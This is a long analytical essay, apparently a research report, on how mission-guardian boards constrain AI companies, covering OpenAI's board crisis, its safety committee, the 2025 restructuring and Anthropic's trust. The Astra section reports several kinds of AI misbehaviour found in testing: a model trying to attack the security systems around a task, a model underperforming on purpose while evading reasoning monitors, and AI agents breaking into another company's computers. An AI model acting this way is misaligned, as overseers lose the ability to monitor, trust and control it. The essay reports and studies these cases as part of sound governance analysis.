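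The main problem is that founders choose this structure, and adjusting for size cannot remove it. A founder has little reason to endow a foundation with a business that is about to fail, and the sample contains only companies that were still operating in 2003. Cautious founders may also be more likely both to set up a foundation and to avoid debt. The headline claim of *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015), a Copenhagen Business School news item about the research, was that industrial foundations survive five times longer than other companies. If the closure rates in the 2018 article stayed constant, they would imply survival about twice as long. In a *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added that the business school and nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had funded the project.

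Patient ownership may also limit growth in a way that matters more in AI than in Danish industry. Thomsen and colleagues note that foundations dislike diluting their ownership, which can leave their companies short of outside capital. A profitable manufacturer can grow from its own earnings, but a company that needs billions for computing power before it makes a profit cannot.

### What investors pay into benefit corporations

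The best evidence on raising capital comes from public benefit corporations (PBCs), although most of them have no mission guardian. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) identified 295 Delaware PBCs that raised early-stage money between 2013 and 2019, in 707 funding rounds worth over $2.5 billion. Nine of the ten investors involved in the most money were ordinary profit-seeking firms. The median round was $2 million for the PBCs, compared with $2.9 million for 21,984 investments that the same firms and incubators had made in other companies, and the gap widened as companies matured.

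| Median round, by stage | PBCs | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $0.085 million | $0.12 million |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The last row is based on only 75 PBC rounds. Dorff and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusts for funding stage, company age, industry and year, and found that when a round is twice as large, the odds that the recipient is a PBC are about 15% lower. They conclude that PBCs receive "slightly smaller" rounds, all else equal.

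That finding may overstate how much PBC status limits access to capital, because founders who choose it may run businesses that need less money. The data also omit PBCs that found no investors and investors who refuse to fund any PBC, which would hide some of the effect. The study compares the size of rounds, not the price of the shares, so it cannot show whether founders gave up more of their company for each dollar. It does rule out the possibility that mainstream investors shun the form. Anthropic, a PBC that also has guardians, raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, a hundred times the largest round in the sample.

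Neither group of studies measures whether the public was better off. A brewer such as Carlsberg, also controlled by a foundation, could survive another century whether its beer did more good or more harm. A PBC could raise as much money as any rival and then sell something dangerous. Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish companies that pursue a social purpose from those that merely advertise one. Ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance come closer to measuring public benefit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries score 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on them. But a highly rated company can still sell a harmful product, and the ratings do not measure the total gain or loss to customers and neighbours from a company's decisions.

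## OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2019 to 2023

Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI's directors controlled the whole company, and they owed its investors no duty to make a profit. Few boards have been in a better legal position to hold back a profitable AI system for the public's sake. But the directors who did not work at OpenAI seem to have had little to do with any of the three especially influential release decisions it made between 2019 and early 2023.

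### The capped-profit company

OpenAI had planned to fund itself through donations. By early 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up the commercial arm, under the charity's board, to take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the company's charter first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

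Fried and Reiter find no fiduciary duty that would have barred OpenAI's nonprofit directors from harming investors. The company had advised those investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), who study nonprofit law, argue that OpenAI's structure was designed to put the charitable purpose first, but the board still had to oversee the business.

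OpenAI also capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and the charity owned anything beyond that. If an investment would either reach the cap or become worthless, a 1% chance of reaching the cap would be enough to break even. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that it was down to a single-digit multiple, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. With a cap of nine times the investment, the break-even chance rises to 11%.

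The cap on investors' returns determined who would get an enormous fortune if OpenAI ever made one. Investors far below the cap still gained from extra revenue like any other shareholder, so the cap did little to slow a launch, and any restraint had to come from the directors or the staff.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed up to $13 billion by 2023, in return for 49% of the commercial arm. It had no vote on the board. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft had a right to a seat but had not used it. Microsoft had other kinds of influence. Much of its investment was time on its computers, which OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.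 The board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI.

### GPT-2, ChatGPT and GPT-4

In February 2019, a month before announcing the new structure, OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two students at Brown University had built and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of computing.

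Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, but no public record shows the board as a whole making any decision about the release. OpenAI also had no product to sell at the time, so it lost almost no money by waiting. GPT-2 was therefore weak evidence of whether mission guardians would give up profit, even though it was the clearest restricted release of the period. A year later OpenAI began selling access to a larger model, GPT-3, without publishing its weights. From then on, keeping control of a model was both cautious and profitable, which makes OpenAI's motives harder to tell apart.

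OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021, testified in May 2026 that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. It didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charity to enrich themselves.

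Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, had already answered this complaint in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research project and built it on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their point about the model is fair, but mostly developers had used it until ChatGPT's free chat window opened it to anyone. The outside directors might well have approved the launch, but nobody asked them, so they had no chance to influence it.

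OpenAI waited longer with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour and staff trained the model to refuse more requests. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for disallowed content. This work therefore made the model somewhat safer, though a company interested only in profit would have wanted much of it too, since customers also prefer a model that doesn't produce harmful content.

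OpenAI also asked forecasters how GPT-4's launch might speed up the race between AI companies. According to the safety report it published with the model, they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect, but OpenAI did not wait. A board with a duty to humanity might have discussed that choice at length, because waiting might have served the public's interest in a slower race but reduced the company's lead. It is unclear whether the outside directors saw the forecast, and nobody has shown that they influenced the release date.

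### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company launched them. It was separate from OpenAI's nonprofit board, which learned about its work mainly through the company's managers.

In late 2022, before the committee had reviewed GPT-4, Microsoft used a version of it in its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged in 2024 that small tests in India had included an early version of what became GPT-4. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described the incident at the Musk trial. She said the model itself posed no huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

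The directors' ignorance of the test was probably a more serious failure than the test itself. Keach Hagey, who has written a book about Altman, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that the independent directors learned of the skipped review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the board the safety committee had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the committee had approved one.

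Mira Murati testified under oath that Altman told her, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety committee. According to The Verge (2026), she answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had been the company's general counsel. Her testimony concerns what Altman told a senior colleague, so it doesn't establish what he told the directors.

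Musk's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, and contended that Altman released it without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if this was true, a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and his opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume. His reasoning is still sound, because directors who hear about a skipped review only afterwards cannot tell in time to act whether the omission was harmless or dangerous.

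### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023, departures had reduced the board to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the outside directors were Toner, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes, so the three outside directors could not have done it by themselves.

Sutskever cast the fourth vote. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He put them in a 52-page memo to the directors, with material that Murati had reportedly supplied. Click2Houston (2026) reported that in the memo he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of pitting executives against one another. Sutskever also had a large financial stake,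 which The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put at about $5 billion by November 2025.

The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and told Altman by video call at noon the next day. In their public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. They gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice. The board made Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest.

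Over the weekend, Microsoft and investors led by Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Kwon told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse. One of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". CTech reported that the remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI had already said, when it created its commercial arm, that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the Anthropic merger, which did not happen.

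On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee. By Monday about 700 of the 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The count later passed 750, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and the same day he publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal, as Fried and Reiter recount.

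The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive but did not immediately rejoin the board. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer.

The staff had a strong financial reason to sign. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. If the company collapsed, those shares might be worth little. Microsoft also promised to match the pay of anyone who moved there, so signing carried little risk. But employees also objected in the letter to how the directors had acted, and many may have meant it. They had lost a leader they liked, with no explanation, and nearly all their colleagues were signing. Comparing signature rates between staff with large and small shareholdings might separate these motives, but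 more than nine in ten signed, so there would be little variation to study.

### Distrust or a dispute about safety

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

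Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently at least part of the motive. They cite press reports that some directors worried about Altman's haste in turning research into products, and that he had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. They concede that people's real motives are often hidden, sometimes even from themselves.

Much of the sworn testimony fits the review. Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there was "no one single cause". Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". No witness in the published accounts described the directors trying to stop a particular model.

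Other evidence supports Fried and Reiter. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This was her impression, but she had been in the room with them that night, and she wrote it before Musk filed his first suit over OpenAI in 2024. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

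The trust and safety explanations for the dismissal overlap. If the directors had no objection to any existing product but expected OpenAI to build something dangerous within a few years, they would need a chief executive who told them the truth about test results. His candour about smaller matters would be their best evidence of whether he would do so. In that case, a breakdown of trust caused the dismissal, and trust mattered in large part because of safety. WilmerHale's finding is stronger evidence against a quarrel over a specific launch than against this longer-term worry.

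The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because the jurors were deciding Musk's claims about the charity.

### The limits of firing a chief executive

Short of firing Altman, the directors could have used their control of the commercial arm to require a board vote before any model above a certain capability went on sale. Nothing public suggests that they did. Their remaining option was dismissal, which endangered the company each time they used it. Suppose firing a chief executive carries a one-in-five chance of wrecking the company. Directors who value the company's mission should then tolerate any single release whose expected harm is less than a fifth of the company's value to that mission. Hardly any ordinary launch would reach that threshold,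 and a small test in India certainly would not. A chief executive can therefore override the board many times on minor matters before the directors find the whole pattern intolerable, which fits Toner's account of the dismissal well.

Even the board's decision to fire Altman depended on information that he and his managers controlled. McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined in 2018, but that it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed. The outside directors instead learned important facts from Twitter, a hallway conversation and eventually two executives who had turned against Altman. A safety committee that reported directly to the board would have told them about the India test, so they would not have had to hear about it by chance.

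The staff and Microsoft could also carry on without the board. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology, and most of the people who knew how to improve it were ready to move. If they had gone, they would have continued much the same work at a conventional company with no board to guard the mission. The director who was prepared to see OpenAI destroyed may have been right that the mission allowed it, but destroying the company would have done little to remove the danger. The move might have slowed the work by some months while the team rebuilt, which has some value if others use the time well, but it would also have permanently ended the charity's control.

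The directors caused some of the failure themselves. WilmerHale found that they acted on a short timetable, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect to destabilise the company. They also misjudged Murati. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Field reported Toner's view that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, not realising that "she was the wind". If the board had published its evidence and lined up a willing successor, it might have kept enough staff to survive. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against using nonprofit control suddenly and without explanation than against nonprofit control in general.

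Fried has gone further and argued that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. He told Gioino that Altman was still there, while the directors and leading researchers who cared about safety had gone. The dismissal may not have caused all of those departures. Sutskever had spent a year considering Altman's faults, and Murati had put her complaints in writing in September 2022, so both might have left anyway. No one has identified a later model that OpenAI would have held back under the old board.

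The dismissal also harmed investors less than it might appear. The employees' share sale went ahead in early 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion. The greater harm was in the terms of later funding. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, investors could demand their money back or a different valuation if it did not remove the nonprofit board's control and the profit cap within two years. Investors may have wanted those terms as much because of the cap as because of the events of 2023, and the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped bring about the dismissal, later founded their own AI companies, and neither company gave the people responsible for protecting its mission the power to override investors.

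## OpenAI's safety committee, 2024 to 2026

The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had relied on him and his managers to tell them whether a model had passed its safety review. In May 2024, six months after his return, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within its board. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024), so he helped oversee his own launches. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had just left OpenAI and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", SecurityWeek reported.

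OpenAI set up the committee two weeks after launching GPT-4o, too late to affect that launch. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers had worked on it from early March to late June 2024, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers and the staff who checked for catastrophic risks did separate work. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have given OpenAI a reason to delay the launch.

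In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman and Bret Taylor left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until managers had dealt with its concerns. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month.

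### The bargain with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, since the charity operates in California and is a Delaware corporation. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted.

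The Foundation controls the PBC through special "Class N" stock, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The memorandum does not describe the removal power as "sole", so stockholders may also be able to remove directors, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements. The Foundation must also approve any change to the PBC's mission, any sale of the company and any new class of shares that votes on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

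On safety and security, the memorandum replaces the balancing that PBC law requires with a stricter rule. The PBC's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The same rule binds the members of the SSC, now a committee of the Foundation. By contract, the committee has an "effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This matters because managers write the thresholds and may not foresee every way a new model could be dangerous.

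The mission-only rule can sometimes justify an early release. Directors may count the good that the release would do, since that benefits humanity, and they might also treat revenue as a means to the mission. A director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead has a mission-based reason to launch before a rival, much like the overconfident company in Tan's model of the AI race, and the rule's wording does not forbid that reasoning.

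California can enforce these terms, which is a large improvement on ordinary PBC law, where only stockholders with a substantial holding can sue. The attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority.

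The terms are still hard to enforce if outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has broken them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, complains that OpenAI has published neither the contract containing the approval right nor its definition of a "safety and security" matter. A narrow definition might not cover the choice of a launch date.

Delaware obtained similar terms. It also required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the PBC's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

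The coalition calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, though it values the safety powers that survived. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) had said many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants.

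### What investors asked for and what they got

Investors had pushed hard for a restructuring. The terms of the October 2024 round let them demand their money back if OpenAI kept its old structure. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said it could reduce its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. At least $10 billion therefore depended on the restructuring.

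Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that nonprofit status had made it hard for OpenAI to raise capital and pay staff in shares. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman went further in Musk's lawsuit, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. Both statements concern the ability to sell ordinary shares, and neither shows that a company must also do without mission guardians.

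Events after the restructuring suggest that OpenAI could raise capital without giving up safety oversight. Investors got rid of the profit cap, but the Foundation kept control and the Safety and Security Committee kept its power to halt releases. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors evidently cared more about the cap than about the committee, or had become so eager to own AI companies that they accepted both the committee and the Foundation's control.

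The guardians may have cost OpenAI's existing owners money even though the company raised $122 billion. If the guardians' powers had made investors value OpenAI at 5% less than they otherwise would have, the company would still have raised the full amount, but existing owners would have given up roughly $5 billion more in stock to get it. Nobody has estimated the actual discount, and there is no otherwise identical company without a Foundation to compare OpenAI with.

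### From test results to a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

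If staff finish a model that is good at breaking into computers, they test it and give the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group recommends safeguards, and Altman or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. The SSC oversees that decision and can overrule it if the committee thinks the safeguards are too weak. Everyone who handles the evidence before it reaches the committee works for the company, so a director who doubts the conclusion has to argue from data that managers supplied.

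The framework has two other weaknesses. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so it omits the committee's power to halt a model that meets the thresholds. OpenAI also no longer uses it to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down because it omits the promise to stop developing Critical models and largely covers models offered to outsiders. When OpenAI published it, the company said that the older framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices beyond what the law requires. That may be true, but OpenAI can more easily drop a promise that is outside the legal document.

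In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). An active safety committee could have settled the meaning of the rule in advance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked OpenAI's committee to do so.

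### GPT-6 Astra

The system faced its hardest test so far in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development and told the White House it planned to delay the release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's computers during testing, but that incident did not involve Astra.

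OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Working with experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Opening a malicious file in the browser was enough to let the model run commands on the computer. OpenAI released Astra two days after publishing the rating.

It required safeguards against criminals using the model for attacks and against the model attacking something on its own initiative. To reduce misuse, staff trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about six times in ten. OpenAI therefore added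 software that scans for abuse, and initially offered the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. Defenders were to get wider access next.

To guard against Astra acting on its own, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the security systems around a very hard task instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring during research adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

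These results deserve somewhat less trust because Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. When staff told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI noted that its evidence came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. Still, a clean test result is less reassuring when a model can hide its reasoning. A concern like this might lead the SSC to use its power to hold back a model that meets the official thresholds.

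Whether OpenAI followed its own rule on Critical models is debatable. The rule says to halt development until safeguards are specified in writing, but OpenAI paused only some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards during the emergency, when the framework should already have set them out. OpenAI had promised on 18 August to revise the framework. It also made the Critical rating official only when it judged the safeguards sufficient, so Astra was never officially rated Critical without adequate protection, although OpenAI had been treating the model as possibly Critical since 7 August.

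The framework probably changed this release. OpenAI stopped profitable work, paid for extra monitoring and told the public why. But it had never announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. A conventional company might also have waited a few weeks right after a security failure as humiliating as OpenAI's, because a cyberattack by its best model would have driven customers away.

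The Foundation's contribution is less clear. OpenAI does not mention the SSC in *Path to Astra*, in the *Safety overview* or in its August account of the pause. The company did say the committee would oversee the investigation into the earlier break-in. The committee may have reviewed Astra closely and approved it, pressed for the delay, or left the matter to management.

### Two delays with no names or dates

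The best evidence that the committee has changed a release comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, which itself caused delays, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, counts this as evidence that OpenAI is honouring the clause on halting releases.

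This is stronger evidence than anything from the old board's time, because Kolter was under oath and described specific requests by people outside management. The testimony also suggests that the committee sees models before launch, which is necessary for its approval to matter.

But nobody has said which two models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A request to finish a test already under way might delay a release by two days, whereas a request to fix a serious flaw might delay it by two months and prevent real harm. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asks for little. OpenAI has never publicly announced that the committee stopped a model. If it published the dates and reasons for past delays, even a year later, outsiders could begin to judge whether the public gained from them.

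### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation can remove the PBC's directors, but most of those directors would have to vote for their own removal. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Those nine included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, three of the four people OpenAI named to the SSC in 2024.

The overlap's one advantage is that directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about the business directly. The old board's ignorance of the business was a large part of what went wrong before 2023. Kolter can attend those meetings as an observer and must receive everything the PBC's directors receive, including any additional safety information. Even so, directors on both boards know only what managers present at meetings.

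Not For Private Gain also lists business ties for six of the ten directors. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead a digital bank and a financial services company that buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI promised California that most of the PBC's directors would be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Customers do not always want a fast release, since an unsafe model could badly harm a bank. The directors' ties raise doubts about how they would act, but do not prove that they would put profit first.

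The Foundation itself has money at stake. If all of the $122 billion raised in March bought new shares, its holding fell to about 22% of the company, worth about $190 billion. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would then cost the Foundation $1.9 billion, nearly twice the minimum of $1 billion it planned to spend in a year. Its directors could sincerely regard that as a loss to the mission, because the money would have paid for medical research. Like the trustees of the Hershey school, they rely on a company's profits to fund their charitable work. Unlike the school's mission, theirs also requires them to guard against harm from the company's products.

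OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent seat when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at the company, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that he may observe the PBC's board but has no vote on it. The Foundation now has two directors who do not also govern the business and nine who do. The two cannot outvote the nine, but Christiano is well placed to notice weak safety arguments, and either of them could resign publicly.

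Full-time staff may matter more to the SSC than expert directors. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation could change this, because the PBC must provide any staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. At the Musk trial, Taylor said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That accurately describes where the safety researchers work, but if it also meant that the PBC alone should check their conclusions, the committee would have little to do.

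### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest training run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

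Assessors have less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee it has not already approved. This could deter the conversations that matter most, since the old board learned of a skipped review from an employee in a hallway. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

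Under the publication terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers Altman's pledge unmet.

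None of the four organisations can stop a release, and they arrived ten weeks after Astra's launch. Their value for future releases depends on who reads their findings in time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a chance to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible when a report might help attackers, but the SSC need not wait for publication. If assessors reported to it directly before a launch, its part-time members would have evidence not prepared by the chief executive's staff, and the power to act on it.

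## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt to a release, but the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) work through the directors they elect. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with this arrangement in place, so public investors had to decide what to pay for shares in a company whose board they could not control.

### From one seat to four

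Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's founders believed that the law did little to constrain AI companies, and that the company could lead on safety only if it also succeeded commercially. Their account is informed but not neutral, because all three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and the law firm of two of them also worked on the listing.

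With PBC status alone, stockholders would have elected every director. Anthropic therefore gave the trustees a special class of shares that initially let them elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trustees have had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

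The slow handover let investors watch the trustees before giving them a majority. It also means that Anthropic's releases before February 2026 provide almost no evidence of how a board chosen mostly by the trust would behave. The months since then provide less evidence than they might have, because for about five of them the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board. Jay Kreps, one of the directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026). The seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

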